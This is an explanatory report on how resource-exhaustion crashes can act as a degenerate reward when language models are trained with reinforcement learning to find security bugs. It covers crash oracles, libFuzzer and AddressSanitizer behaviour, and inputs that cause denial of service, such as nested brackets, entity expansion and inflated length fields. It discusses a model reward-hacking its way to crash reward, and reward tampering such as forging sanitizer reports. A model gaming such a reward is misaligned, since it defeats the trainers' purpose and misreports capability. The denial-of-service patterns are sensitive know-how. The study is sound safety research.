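# Resource-exhaustion crashes as degenerate rewards for bug-finding models

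## Paying a model for crashes, and what counts as a crash

Language models have recently been trained to find security bugs through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, an automatic procedure scores each one, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The simplest score for bug-finding is whether the model's input crashed the program. Some crashes reveal a memory-safety bug, where a program reads or writes memory it should not, and an attacker can sometimes use such a bug to take control of the machine. A resource-exhaustion crash, which happens when a program reaches a limit on memory, time or stack, may show only that the input needed more than the test setup allowed. If it earns the same score and takes less skill to produce, the reward is degenerate, meaning that an easy, generic strategy can earn it without the ability the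 trainer wanted to teach.

Fuzzing tests a program by running it on very many generated inputs and watching for failures. It treats crashes as evidence of bugs. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers fuzz the video library FFmpeg by feeding it millions of random video files. Because a library does not run by itself, the tester writes a harness, or fuzz target, which is a small program that passes one input to the code under test. LLVM's *libFuzzer*, the manual for a widely used fuzzing tool, describes the harness as a single function that takes an array of bytes and passes it to the library. According to the manual, that function must tolerate any input, including empty, malformed or huge ones. A very large file is therefore as legitimate a test as a small one.

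### From input to reward

In *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, Brumley (2026) illustrates the training loop with a toy program that crashes on a long enough run of the letter A. Suppose it crashes because it copies its input into a buffer, a fixed-size block of memory, without checking the input's length. The model works inside a container, a sealed environment that behaves the same way on every run, and has tools for reading and writing files there. It reads the code, writes a file of ten thousand As and submits it as a proof-of-concept input, which is evidence that a bug exists.

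The harness passes the file to the program, which the trainer has compiled with a sanitizer. A sanitizer is compiler instrumentation that stops a program and prints a report when it detects a fault. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* describes the sanitizer of that name, which catches accesses outside a buffer and uses of freed memory, and typically halves the program's speed. When the copy runs past the end of the buffer, AddressSanitizer prints the type of fault and the chain of function calls that led to it. The process then exits with a non-zero status, which conventionally indicates failure.

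A crash oracle runs an input and determines whether the result counts as a crash. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026), a study of AI agents that look for vulnerabilities, describes one in full. A server copies the submitted input into a fresh container with no network, a memory limit and a timeout, and runs the harness there. The oracle returns "true" if any of three sanitizers printed a report, or if the process ended with an abort or a segmentation fault (the operating system stopped it for touching memory it wasn't allowed to access). It returns "false" if the run only timed out, was killed from outside, or merely leaked memory. An oracle that checked only for an abnormal exit would be shorter to write, but would also count the timeouts and kills.

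The verdict becomes a number, and the number changes the policy, which is the model seen as a rule for choosing actions. Say the model makes 16 attempts at one task. Two crash the program and earn 1; the rest earn 0. In the simplest version of the method, each attempt's advantage $A_i$ is its reward minus the group's average of 0.125, so the two successes get 0.875 and the fourteen failures get −0.125. Training then moves the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

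$$\sum_{i} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q),$$

where $\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ is the probability that the policy gives to attempt $o_i$ on task $q$. A positive advantage pushes that probability up and a negative one pushes it down. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on a model that practised on security tasks among many others, uses groups of 16 and an objective of this form with several refinements. Nothing in the sum records why a program crashed. If the two successes were timeouts and the oracle counted them, whatever led to those timeouts would become more likely.

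Crashes suit this loop because nobody has to grade them by hand. Xiaomi's training run produced about 25,000 attempts per step across all its tasks, and at that volume a check has to be automatic and use little compute. Written claims of a bug are less reliable. Brumley reports that models "will always say they were successful hacking", and Xiaomi's team found that a language model acting as judge gave different verdicts on the same input in different runs. A crash is harder to fake because anyone can rerun the input that caused it.

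Crashes are also common enough to learn from. Carlini and colleagues ran two earlier Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a five-step severity scale. Each model reached the lowest step in 150 to 175 cases, the second in about 100, and the third in one. Neither reached the fifth step, full control of a program, so a reward for full control alone would have given them nothing to learn from.

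There is also good evidence that sanitizer reports of memory errors are reliable. Carlini and colleagues sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and all 112 were real. According to its manual, LLVM's AddressSanitizer should produce no false positives, except from one optional check on container types that is prone to them. This evidence applies only to memory errors, not to processes that stopped because they ran out of time.

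### A broken rule and a broken limit

Consider three runs that all end abnormally.

The example program in Microsoft's *error heap buffer overflow* requests nine bytes from the heap, the pool of memory a program draws on while it runs, and then copies ten bytes into that space. This is a heap buffer overflow, and AddressSanitizer stops the program at the tenth byte. Reading past the end of a buffer is a related fault. Trail of Bits' *Understanding AddressSanitizer* (2024) walks through a loop that does this when its counter reaches 4.

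An image decoder might receive a file that declares a picture 30,000 pixels wide and 30,000 high. At four bytes per pixel, the decoder needs 3.6 gigabytes of memory, which it requests and starts to fill. If the test setup allows two gigabytes, roughly libFuzzer's default, the run ends as an OOM (out of memory), meaning it was stopped for exceeding a memory limit. With eight gigabytes, the same decoder would very likely finish the file and exit normally.

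Suppose an input makes the program sort and compare records for 90 seconds. A 60-second limit would stop the run and count it as a timeout, but with libFuzzer's default limit of 1,200 seconds the run would finish normally.

The nine-byte program broke a rule of the C language, which does not define what happens when a program writes outside the memory it requested. Writing the tenth byte is illegal under any memory or time limit. The decoder and the slow sort broke no such rule. They exceeded limits that somebody chose, and the same run of the same code can succeed under a higher limit.

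The setup also affects whether anyone notices the overflow. Without the sanitizer, the nine-byte program would probably exit normally, because memory allocators tend to round small requests up and the stray byte would land in unused padding. The write would still be out of bounds, whereas the decoder has no fault to notice until someone picks a limit.

The choice of limit can matter more than anything else in deciding what counts as a crash. According to *libFuzzer Integration Reference*, a guide to fuzzing Chrome, some of the browser's components, such as its page-rendering engine Blink, need more than the default memory limit just to start. With that default, an oracle that counted OOMs as crashes could reward a model for an empty file. LLVM notes that AddressSanitizer also increases memory use by an amount that depends on the program, and that stack use has grown as much as threefold.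 Because of this extra memory use and the halved speed, an input can exceed a limit in the instrumented build but stay well within it in the version that users run.

The distinction is not always clear. An endless loop in a file parser is a defect, and an input that triggers one will exceed any time limit. A single timeout doesn't show whether the program is stuck in an endless loop or running a sort that would finish in 90 seconds. Rerunning the input with a higher limit helps, but it only identifies runs that finish within that limit.

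Stack exhaustion, or running out of call-stack space, is awkward for another reason. The call stack holds a record of every function call in progress, and its size is again a setting, so a program that calls itself too many times breaks a limit in the same way as the decoder. Yet the run usually ends in a segmentation fault, and AddressSanitizer may print a report for it. The oracle in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, which discards timeouts and kills, would by its stated rule count such a run as a crash. (A stack buffer overflow, despite the name, is something else: a memory-safety bug in which a program writes past the end of a buffer that happens to sit on the stack.)

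### Reward hacking with an honest oracle

Reward hacking occurs when a learner earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. The standard example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which OpenAI researchers rewarded an agent for points, assuming that points would track progress in the race. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the course.

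Their NetHack example is closer to the case of crashes. Winning this dungeon game is so rare that a reward for winning alone gives a learner no usable signal, so trainers commonly reward the game score, which also counts monsters killed and gold collected. In a 2021 contest, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there. Rewarding crashes instead of serious vulnerabilities is roughly like rewarding the score instead of winning. Crashes are far more frequent and easy to measure, but a model can also cause them without finding a serious vulnerability.

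A model can earn a crash reward by submitting the 30,000-pixel image without cheating in the ordinary sense. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates reward gaming, where the agent exploits a badly specified reward, from reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides tampering into interference with the reward function and interference with its inputs. For a crash reward, rewriting the oracle's code would be the first kind, and getting the program to print a forged AddressSanitizer report might be the second. Submitting the image is neither, because the file is a legitimate input, the harness is untouched, and the oracle correctly reports that the process died at its memory limit.

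This affects the remedy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* recommends hardening the software and hardware to counter tampering, and making the reward more accurate to counter gaming. Stricter container isolation would not stop a model from earning reward with the oversized image, so the remedy has to change what earns reward.

An oracle that counts an OOM as a crash is correct, but a crash isn't always a bug worth finding. Automatic graders often have a different fault, which is that they accept wrong answers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) planted realistic errors of this kind in graders for mathematics, structured tool calls and code, and found that search and simple reinforcement learning exploited them, producing behaviour with high reward and low correctness. It also found that real open-source validators can accept, by design, answers that a stricter task would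 reject, which is closer to the OOM case.

The harm a crash can cause does not depend neatly on whether it comes from a memory error or resource exhaustion. Carlini and colleagues describe a 16-year-old memory-safety bug in FFmpeg that lets an attacker write a few bytes out of bounds, but they think it would be hard to exploit. They also describe a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that lets a remote attacker crash any machine that answers over TCP, the internet's main transport protocol. The harm they describe is that machines stop working, and they rank the flaw as the most critical they found in that system. Its immediate cause is a write through a null pointer, not exhaustion, but an input that ties up a server's memory can do the same kind of harm. Some resource-exhaustion crashes are therefore denial-of-service vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker make a service unavailable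 with little effort.

So it is unclear whether a crash reward should exclude resource exhaustion. How does a small input use up a program's memory, time or stack, and what do fuzzing tools call the result? How often does this happen, and does the crash recur when the same input runs again? Would a policy rewarded for any crash drift toward exhaustion, and which reward rules would prevent that? The hardest thing to estimate may be how many real denial-of-service vulnerabilities a model would miss if such a rule stopped rewarding it for finding them.

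## How inputs exhaust memory, time and the call stack

In most file formats, a small input can make a program do a lot of work. A few bytes in a header can declare an image of almost any size, and a small compressed file can expand into a large amount of data. If a program did only a small, fixed amount of work for each byte it read, an input would have to be about two gigabytes to make it use two gigabytes of memory.

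Amplification measures the gap. It is the amount of a resource that a run uses, divided by the number of bytes in the input:

$$a = \frac{R}{n}$$

An input's amplification is $a = R/n$, where $R$ is the memory, time or stack used and $n$ is the length of the input. A 12-byte header that makes a program request 4 GB has an amplification of about 333 million, while a 100 MB file that needs 100 MB of memory has an amplification of 1. If $a$ stays constant as the input grows, a run reaches a limit $L$ once the input is longer than $L/a$ bytes. With a memory limit of 2 GB, a file with an amplification of 1 must be larger than 2 GB to cause a crash. A website could block such a file by capping upload size, but no usable cap would block a 12-byte input.

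Security researchers usually name the underlying flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue that the non-profit MITRE runs. CWE-789 covers oversized allocations, CWE-407 inefficient algorithms and CWE-674 uncontrolled recursion. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which models try to crash open-source programs through a harness. Nine of its 77 tasks are built from CWE-789 bugs, two from CWE-674 and one from CWE-407. Sheng and colleagues picked the bug reports by hand, so these counts don't show how common each flaw is.

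### Memory

Binary formats often put the length of a piece of data just before the data, so that a program can set aside the right amount of space in one step:

```
size   = read_4_bytes(file)
buffer = malloc(size)            # request memory from the heap
fill_with_zeros(buffer, size)
copy_from(file, buffer)
```

Four bytes can hold any number up to 4,294,967,295, so an input with all four at their maximum makes this code request about 4.3 GB, even if the file ends after those bytes. MITRE's *CWE-789* defines the flaw as allocating memory based on an untrusted size without checking that the size is within expected limits. Its example is nearly the same code, with a size of 12345678 in hexadecimal, or 305,419,896 bytes.

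For uncompressed data, the programmer can fix this by comparing the declared size with the number of bytes left in the file. That check doesn't work for compressed images, because an all-white picture 30,000 pixels wide and high can take up very little space on disk, so the programmer has to choose a maximum size instead. An input that declares slightly less than the maximum is then legitimate, however much memory it uses.

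Most operating systems assign physical memory to an allocation only when the program first writes to it, so a program that requests 4 GB and never touches it might use almost none. A test tool can monitor the size of each request, the memory in use, or both. LLVM has separate libFuzzer test programs for single large requests and for accumulated allocations.

In some languages the allocation isn't visible in the code. In a Perl example from MITRE, a program stores a message at an array position supplied by the user. Perl extends arrays automatically, so the ten-digit input 2,147,483,648 makes the interpreter try to build an array of that length, and the program exits with an out-of-memory error.

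An inflated length field can also cause a memory-safety bug, and a small change in its value can determine whether that happens. For example, a program might read a count, multiply it by 4 bytes per item in 32-bit arithmetic, and allocate the result. A count of 1,073,741,823 requests 4,294,967,292 bytes, which may exhaust memory. If the count is two higher, the product overflows 32 bits and wraps around to 4, so the program allocates four bytes and then copies data past the end of the buffer. MITRE notes that CWE-789, memory allocation with an excessive size value, is closely related to integer overflow, and groups it with memory-safety weaknesses. Sheng and colleagues list it under denial of service and other faults, which fits better when the allocation is as large as the program intended, because nothing then reads or writes out of bounds.

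A check on each allocation doesn't help when the program makes a great many of them:

```
while not at_end(file):
    item = new Item(read_value(file))   # always small
    list.append(item)                   # no check on the total
```

GCVE's *Improperly Controlled Sequential Memory Allocation* (CWE-1325) describes how a product may limit the memory for any single object but leave the combined total unlimited. For example, a text file that consists of `0,` repeated 50 million times is 100 MB long. If the program requests 40 bytes for each number, which is not unusual once bookkeeping is included, it needs 2 GB in total, an amplification of 20.

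Compression gives much higher ratios. The method behind gzip can shrink a long run of one character by a factor of about a thousand, so 2 MB of compressed data can unpack to roughly 2 GB:

```
output = empty
while block = next_block(archive):
    output = output + decompress(block)   # no check on length(output)
```

The input can look normal after unpacking. XML, for example, permits any amount of white space, and GCVE records a case in which a server could crash a client by sending gzipped XML with a large amount of it.

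Entity expansion does something similar without a compressor. XML lets a document define a short name, called an entity, that stands for a longer text, and the longer text can contain other entities:

```
e0 = "abc"
e1 = e0 e0 e0 e0 e0 e0 e0 e0 e0 e0
e2 = e1 e1 e1 e1 e1 e1 e1 e1 e1 e1
...
e9 = e8 e8 e8 e8 e8 e8 e8 e8 e8 e8
document: e9
```

Expanding `e9` gives a billion copies of `abc`, or 3 GB. In XML each definition takes about 55 bytes and the whole file a little over 500, so the output is more than 5 million times the size of the file. One more line would multiply the output by ten. CVE Find's *CWE-674 Detalhe* reproduces the general description of this attack, in which nested macro-like structures make a parser substitute data repeatedly, using up memory and processor time. A program that stores the expanded text will run out of memory, while one that passes it along piece by piece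 will just take a very long time.

MITRE puts XML entity expansion under CWE-674, uncontrolled recursion, although the definitions here nest only nine deep and use very little stack. The CWE class describes a flaw in the code and isn't a reliable guide to which limit a test run will hit.

### Time

An infinite loop needs very little input. Many formats consist of chunks, each with its own length, and a program can skip a chunk that it doesn't recognise by moving forward by that length:

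```
position = 0
while position < length(file):
    chunk_length = read_4_bytes(file, position)
    position = position + chunk_length
```

If the length is zero, the position never changes, and the program rereads the same four bytes until something stops it. The amplification in running time therefore has no upper bound. This bug belongs to the broad weakness class CWE-834, excessive iteration. The usual fix is a one-line check that rejects any chunk too short to contain its own length field.

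Other inputs would finish eventually. MITRE's *CWE-407* describes algorithms whose worst case is inefficient and which an attacker can push into that worst case with a crafted input. One of its examples is a C++ library for image metadata that repeated much of its parsing whenever it met an invalid character. In outline:

```
for i from 1 to n:
    if file[i] is invalid:
        parse again from 1 to i
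```

The slowdown is unnoticeable on an ordinary file with one or two bad characters. If all $n$ characters are invalid, the program takes about $n^2/2$ steps, or $n/2$ steps per byte, so the amplification grows with the length of the input. At a billion steps per second, a file of 10,000 bytes takes 50 million steps, or a twentieth of a second, and a file of one million bytes takes 500 billion steps, or more than eight minutes. MITRE lists CWE-407 as a child of CWE-405, "Asymmetric Resource Consumption (Amplification)".

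Some inputs that cause quadratic running time take work to construct. A hash table sorts keys into buckets to look them up quickly, and it becomes slow if many keys land in the same bucket, because each new key then has to be compared with all the earlier ones. To cause this on purpose, an attacker needs keys that collide under the program's particular hash function, and repeating one character won't produce them.

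Exponential work needs far less input. MITRE's example is a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, that checks whether a string looks like a sentence:

```
^(\w+\s?)*$
```

It accepts one or more word characters followed by an optional space, any number of times over. Consider a string of $n$ letters followed by an exclamation mark. It can't match, but a backtracking engine, which tries alternatives one by one, finds that out only after trying every way to cut the letters into groups. There are $n-1$ gaps between letters and each may or may not be a cut, which gives

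$$2^{\,n-1}$$

combinations. Thirty letters give about 537 million and forty give about 550 billion.

### Stack

Each unfinished function call occupies a block of the call stack known as a frame, which holds the function's local variables and the address at which the caller should resume. Recursion, in which a function calls itself, is the natural way to read nested data, and it adds a frame for every level:

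```
function parse_value():
    if next_character() == "[":
        parse_value()          # returns only when the inner value ends
        expect("]")
```

If a file contains only opening brackets, none of the parser's calls can return before the end of the file. The file isn't valid JSON (the text format for data in which brackets enclose lists), but the parser would detect the missing closing brackets only at the end, and it may run out of stack space before then.

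The stack ends at a guard page, a small region of memory that the program may neither read nor write. Each nested call moves the stack pointer, which marks the end of the part in use, closer to the guard page. Eventually a call tries to write its frame there, the processor raises a fault, and the operating system ends the process with a segmentation fault. Java and Python do their own checks and raise an error that the program can catch. *Input-Driven Recursion* (Challande and Swain, 2024), a white paper from the security firm Trail of Bits, advises against relying on catching this error, because by the time it appears the program has used up the stack and other parts of the system may start to fail.

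MITRE's *CWE-674* defines the flaw as a failure to control how much recursion takes place. It describes a larger stack as only a limited remedy, because an attacker can often nest the input more deeply. A depth counter that rejects input beyond, say, 100 levels works better, and so does rewriting the function as a loop that stores its state in heap memory. Challande and Swain prefer the loop, partly because programmers find counters tedious and forget them.

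The recursion can involve several functions. Sheng and colleagues recorded a crash in the image software ImageMagick, on an input of 150,032 bytes, in which four functions called each other in a circle: initialising an error record led to creating a linked list, then to acquiring a lock, then to acquiring another error record, which also had to be initialised. The stack ran out inside the fuzzing engine's allocation code in one run and inside the sanitizer's bookkeeping in another. The defect was in neither place, because the function at the top of the report is simply the one that was running when the stack ran out.

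Longer cycles of recursive calls use more stack per byte of input, as Challande and Swain point out. If each level of nesting goes through four functions with 256-byte frames, it uses 1 KiB, and 8,192 levels fill an 8 MiB stack.

Deep recursion can come from references as well as brackets. Challande and Swain overflowed the call stack in a check in the build server Jenkins with 10,000 environment variables, each defined in terms of the one before. References can also form a cycle. To save space, a domain name in a DNS packet may contain a two-byte pointer to another place in the packet, and GitHub's *Trapster Community* (2026) describes a decoder that called itself once per pointer without checking for cycles.

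A parser that avoids recursion may still produce a deeply nested object that other code has to traverse. Tarbinian (2025), in *Stack overflow with destructor chain after JSON.parse with deeply nested JSON*, reported that the WebKit browser engine could parse JSON nested about 6,000 levels deep and then overflow the stack while freeing the resulting data.

Recursion can also exhaust memory before it exhausts the stack. In the search engine Elasticsearch, Challande and Swain found a recursive check that created a new string on every call. They note that if it had created a large array each time, the program could have run out of heap memory first and crashed with an out-of-memory error.

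### Twenty thousand brackets

Suppose a parser uses one 256-byte frame for each opening bracket and has a stack of 8 MiB, a common default on Linux. The stack holds

$$\frac{8{,}388{,}608}{256} = 32{,}768$$

nested calls. Now compile the same parser with AddressSanitizer and suppose that this triples the frame to 768 bytes. The stack then holds about 10,900 calls. A file of 20,000 opening brackets needs 5.1 MB of stack in the ordinary build, which finishes reading and reports a syntax error. In the instrumented build it would need 15.4 MB, so the process crashes.

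The sanitizer enlarges frames by surrounding local variables with red zones, strips of padding that no correct code touches. It detects an access slightly past the end of a variable because the access lands in a red zone. A function with several small arrays can end up with more padding than data. Tripling is the largest increase that LLVM mentions, so the example is a bad case and many functions will grow less.

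Heap memory also grows. According to LLVM's manual, the overhead is greatest for small allocations. The 50 million numbers from the earlier example would therefore incur more overhead than one big image. Lam (2019) asked on the tool's mailing list, in *How much extra memory do ASAN builds use?*, whether a 2012 figure of 3.4 times still held. The developer Evgenii Stepanov replied that large programs often needed two to three times as much memory.

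Are 256 bytes per bracket realistic? A programmer who goes by lovasoa measured something close to this. The test program in lovasoa (2017), in *Nesting levels for JSON parsers*, fed 23 JSON libraries balanced arrays such as `[[[]]]` on a machine with an 8 MiB stack and searched for the smallest depth at which each one failed. These are some of the results, last updated in 2022:

| Library | Depth at failure | File size | What happened |
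|---|---|---|---|
| System.Text.Json (C#) | 65 | 130 bytes | built-in depth limit |
| json (Python) | 995 | 2 KB | recursion limit |
| std.json (D) | 37,370 | 75 KB | segmentation fault |
| RapidJSON (C++) | 87,266 | 175 KB | segmentation fault |
| json (Nim) | 104,769 | 209 KB | segmentation fault |
| encoding/json (Go) | 1,973,784 | 3.9 MB | fatal error at a 1 GB stack limit |
| Newtonsoft.Json (C#) | none found | – | – |

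Dividing 8 MiB by the depth gives about 224 bytes per level for the D library, 96 for RapidJSON and 80 for Nim. The assumed frame is close to the D library's and too large for the other two. If instrumentation tripled their stack use, 20,000 brackets would crash the D parser but not RapidJSON, which would crash at about 29,000. Depths from about 29,000 to 87,000 would still crash the instrumented build of RapidJSON but not the uninstrumented one.

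GitHub's *Stack overflow in Jsonxx* (2022), a vulnerability record for a C++ JSON parser, describes stack exhaustion specifically in a build with AddressSanitizer.

### Stack exhaustion and stack buffer overflow

The Jsonxx record also carries the wrong label. Its text describes exhaustion, but GitHub filed it under CWE-121, the class for stack buffer overflows, which are a different fault:

```
function greet(name):
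    buffer = 256 bytes on the stack
    copy(name, buffer)           # no check on the length of name
```

A single call with a 300-byte name is enough to overflow the 256-byte buffer. The copy overwrites the memory beyond it, which may include the address where the program resumes when the function returns. An attacker who controls that address can choose what the program runs next, and MITRE's *CWE-121* lists the execution of unauthorised code among the consequences. A larger stack would not help, because the buffer would still be 256 bytes.

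When recursion exhausts the stack, by contrast, each function writes only to its own frame until one frame reaches the guard page. The process then usually stops, which may matter a great deal for a server but does not by itself give anyone control of it.

Part of the confusion comes from people using "stack overflow" for both faults, which is why MITRE discourages the phrase. "Stack exhaustion" is somewhat ambiguous too, because MITRE also uses it for a single oversized allocation on the stack. One example under CWE-789 stores the result of 5 minus 6 as an unsigned number, which becomes 4,294,967,295 on a 32-bit system, and then tries to reserve that many bytes in one frame. The code has no recursion, and the fix is to check the number.

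### Large inputs

Increasing the input size affects these mechanisms differently. Ten times as many brackets need ten times as much stack, and ten times as many list items need about ten times as much memory. With the quadratic parser, an input ten times as long takes a hundred times as long to read. Adding 100 MB of padding to the 12-byte header doesn't change the 4 GB request, but it reduces the amplification from 333 million to about 40.

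A large enough input can also exceed a limit when the parser has no particular flaw. lovasoa observes that a depth limit does not stop a parser from using resources in proportion to its input. If a parser needs 20 bytes of memory per byte of input, a 100 MB file will reach a 2 GB limit, and the crash may show only that the parser stores numbers rather wastefully. Dividing the memory used by the input's length at least separates that case from a crash caused by 12 bytes. This ratio is easy to compute and requires no knowledge of the code, but it doesn't establish whether the crash matters, which depends on whether an attacker could deliver the file to a real service.

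Large inputs are easy to make. A model with a command line can write 100,000 brackets with one short instruction, and 100 million by changing the number in it.

### One template, many parsers

The bracket file contains almost nothing specific to the program it crashes. A developer who tested a range of JSON parsers reported on seriot.ch (2016) that nested structures crashed two of five C libraries and two of three older Objective-C ones. A long string of opening brackets also crashed Xcode, Apple's programming environment. These were separate code bases, but they all recursed without a limit.

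The same method works on other formats with a different repeated unit. In Protocol Buffers, Google's binary format for exchanging structured data, a byte with the value 19 can open a group that may contain further groups. Challande and Swain crashed a Java version of its parser with a file of five million such bytes. They also overflowed the stack of the Rust compiler with a program containing `1+` ten thousand times, and the stack of a Java library with a path made of `/a` repeated ten thousand times. GitHub's *smol-toml has a Denial of Service via malicious TOML document* (2024) gives a proof of concept that nests `{e=` 9,999 times against a configuration-file parser. About 74 KB of nested query was enough to overflow the stack of a PHP parser for the query language GraphQL, according to GitHub's *webonyx/graphql-php has unbounded recursion in parser that causes stack overflow* (2026).

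Unbounded recursion also occurs in software maintained by security-conscious organisations. Trail of Bits' *Don't recurse on untrusted input* (2025) lists five such Java projects in which a fairly simple automated search found it. Most of Google's Protocol Buffers code had depth counters, but its developers had overlooked one path.

The template also fails often. Of the 23 libraries in lovasoa's comparison, four are noted as crashing outright, as is a fifth that has since been fixed. Many of the others stop cleanly at a built-in limit. Plenty of recursive code is also safe because its depth is bounded. Challande and Swain's search flagged 683 recursive functions in Elasticsearch's non-test code. One of them calls itself once per level of a map grid, but other code limits the grid to 12 levels. Determining whether an attacker could make the rest recurse deeply enough to overflow the stack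 required manual review.

Still, these inputs take little effort to try. Writing the bracket file requires knowing only that the format allows nesting, and inflating a length field requires knowing only where the field is. The second template carries over to other programs about as well as the first. MITRE's examples of CWE-789 include a length field that made a network service exit, an oversized Content-Length header that crashed a messaging program, and an image with too many colour bands. Equally crude inputs can trigger some memory-safety bugs, as with the toy program that crashed on a long run of As. But a buffer overflow in well-tested code usually depends on a particular combination of values that gets past the program's existing checks, and a combination that works on one parser rarely works on another.

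## How libFuzzer, sanitizers and OSS-Fuzz detect and label exhaustion

A file of 100,000 brackets may be recorded as a crash, an OOM or nothing at all, depending on which tool reacts first. libFuzzer runs the harness and enforces its own limits. AddressSanitizer runs in the same process and checks memory accesses. If the run happens at Google, ClusterFuzz, which runs fuzzers on many machines, then sorts the result. OSS-Fuzz is Google's free service that uses ClusterFuzz to fuzz open-source projects.

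### libFuzzer's limits

libFuzzer calls the harness over and over inside one process, each time with a slightly altered input. Four of its options matter for exhaustion. Most of the defaults below come from LLVM's *FuzzerFlags.def*, the source file that defines the options. The one for input length comes from LLVM's *FuzzerLoop.cpp*, which contains the main loop.

| Option | Default | How libFuzzer applies it |
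|---|---|---|
| `timeout` | 1,200 seconds | a recurring alarm compares the clock with the start of the current run |
| `rss_limit_mb` | 2,048 MB | a separate thread checks the process's peak memory once a second |
| `malloc_limit_mb` | same as `rss_limit_mb` | a hook checks the size of every allocation |
| `max_len` | length of the largest seed file, but at least 4,096 bytes and at most 1 MiB | libFuzzer generates no longer input |

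These numbers probably won't change. According to LLVM's manual, libFuzzer's original developers now work on another fuzzer, Centipede, and users should expect little beyond fixes for important bugs.

When the alarm goes off, libFuzzer checks how long the current run has lasted. If the run has reached the limit, libFuzzer saves the input, prints a stack trace and exits. It measures wall-clock time, not processor time, so on a busy machine the same input can time out after doing less work. If a run finishes but takes ten seconds or more and is over 10 per cent slower than the slowest so far, libFuzzer saves the input as a "slow unit" and continues fuzzing.

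libFuzzer checks memory in two ways because a program can exhaust it in one request or in many. The hook handles single requests, stopping any program that asks for 2,048 MB or more at once before it writes to the new memory. It would stop the decoder on the picture 30,000 pixels wide and high, which needs 3.6 GB. A picture 23,000 pixels wide and high needs about 2,018 MB as libFuzzer counts megabytes, so the request passes. The second check applies as the decoder fills that memory. LLVM's *FuzzerDriver.cpp* starts a thread that wakes every second and looks up the most physical memory the process has held at any moment. A bare libFuzzer process takes 31 MB in the manual's sample run, so the picture would bring the total to about 2,049 MB, just over the 2,048 MB limit.

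Both checks lead to the same label. LLVM's *fuzzer oom*, a test from libFuzzer's suite, expects an out-of-memory message in either case and confirms that an `rss_limit_mb` of 0 means no limit.

libFuzzer installs the hook that checks single memory requests only when leak detection is on, because the two features use the same mechanism. A tester who turns leak detection off to save time also loses this check, and a program could then request 4 GB, leave it untouched and finish normally.

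Because libFuzzer checks peak memory only once a second, it can also save the wrong input. Suppose that during a long session an input builds up 3 GB from small allocations in 0.4 seconds and finishes. The recorded peak never goes down, so it is still above the limit at the next check, and libFuzzer saves whichever input is running by then, which may be ten harmless bytes. When a tester reruns a single file, libFuzzer can instead miss excessive memory use. The first check comes after one second, so a run that uses 3 GB and finishes in 0.8 seconds ends normally.

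Unlike the other limits, the length limit restricts the inputs libFuzzer generates, not the resources a run may use. Without seed files, the limit is 4,096 bytes, and libFuzzer starts with much shorter inputs and lengthens them slowly. A session with this limit could never produce the file of 20,000 brackets that crashed the instrumented parser.

libFuzzer's default limit on the length of generated inputs does not restrict a model. A crash oracle typically runs the harness on a finished file, and in that mode libFuzzer shortens the file only if someone has set `max_len` explicitly. A model could submit 100 MB of brackets to a harness that, with default settings, had never received a generated input longer than 1 MiB.

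### File names, messages and exit codes

When a run fails during fuzzing, libFuzzer prints a message, saves the input under a name that begins with the kind of failure, and exits with a numeric code. These are the combinations that matter here, with made-up sizes and times:

```
libFuzzer: out-of-memory (malloc(4294967295))            oom-       71
libFuzzer: out-of-memory (used: 2049Mb; limit: 2048Mb)   oom-       71
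libFuzzer: timeout after 1200 seconds                    timeout-   70
libFuzzer: deadly signal                                 crash-     77
libFuzzer: fuzz target exited                            crash-     77
```

"Deadly signal" means that libFuzzer caught a segmentation fault, an abort or something similar. "Fuzz target exited" means that the code under test ended the process during a run. Some exhaustion is reported as "fuzz target exited" because many C programs call `malloc` through a small function that prints "out of memory" and exits when a request fails. libFuzzer then saves the input with the prefix `crash-`, although the cause was memory.

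The exit codes come from LLVM's *fuzzer::FuzzingOptions*, the source file that sets them. The manual incorrectly lists 77 for both timeouts and out-of-memory failures, so a script that checks only for 77 will miss both. A script that accepts any non-zero code will count them as crashes. Users can change the timeout code with an option, but the flags file has no such option for the out-of-memory code.

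libFuzzer saves no copy when it runs individual files, so an oracle that reruns a submitted file can't use the prefixes and has to rely on the message or the exit code.

libFuzzer also has an experimental mode that spreads the work over several child processes. In that mode it saves inputs that cause OOMs and timeouts and keeps fuzzing, but by default it stops at any other crash. libFuzzer's developers evidently expected testers to want to get past exhaustion and look for something else.

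### AddressSanitizer's reports

libFuzzer has no stack limit of its own. When recursion reaches the guard page in an instrumented build, AddressSanitizer handles the resulting fault. The handler is itself a function and needs stack space, so AddressSanitizer gives it a small separate stack to run on. It then compares the address that caused the fault with the stack pointer. If the two are close together, it prints a report of type `stack-overflow`. If they are far apart, the report says `SEGV`, the general label for a segmentation fault.

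In a build without a sanitizer, the fault handler may have no spare stack to run on. The process can then die from a segmentation fault without printing a message or saving a file.

libFuzzer learns of a sanitizer report through a callback, a function that it registers at the start and that AddressSanitizer calls just before it ends the process. The callback saves the current input as `crash-` whatever the type of report. A file of brackets and a heap buffer overflow therefore get the same prefix. They normally get the same exit code too, since AddressSanitizer uses its own code, 1 by default, for every kind of error. Only the text of the report separates them, and even there the difference is small. AddressSanitizer calls stack exhaustion `stack-overflow` and the memory-safety bug `stack-buffer-overflow`, so a script that searches the output for "overflow" will match both.

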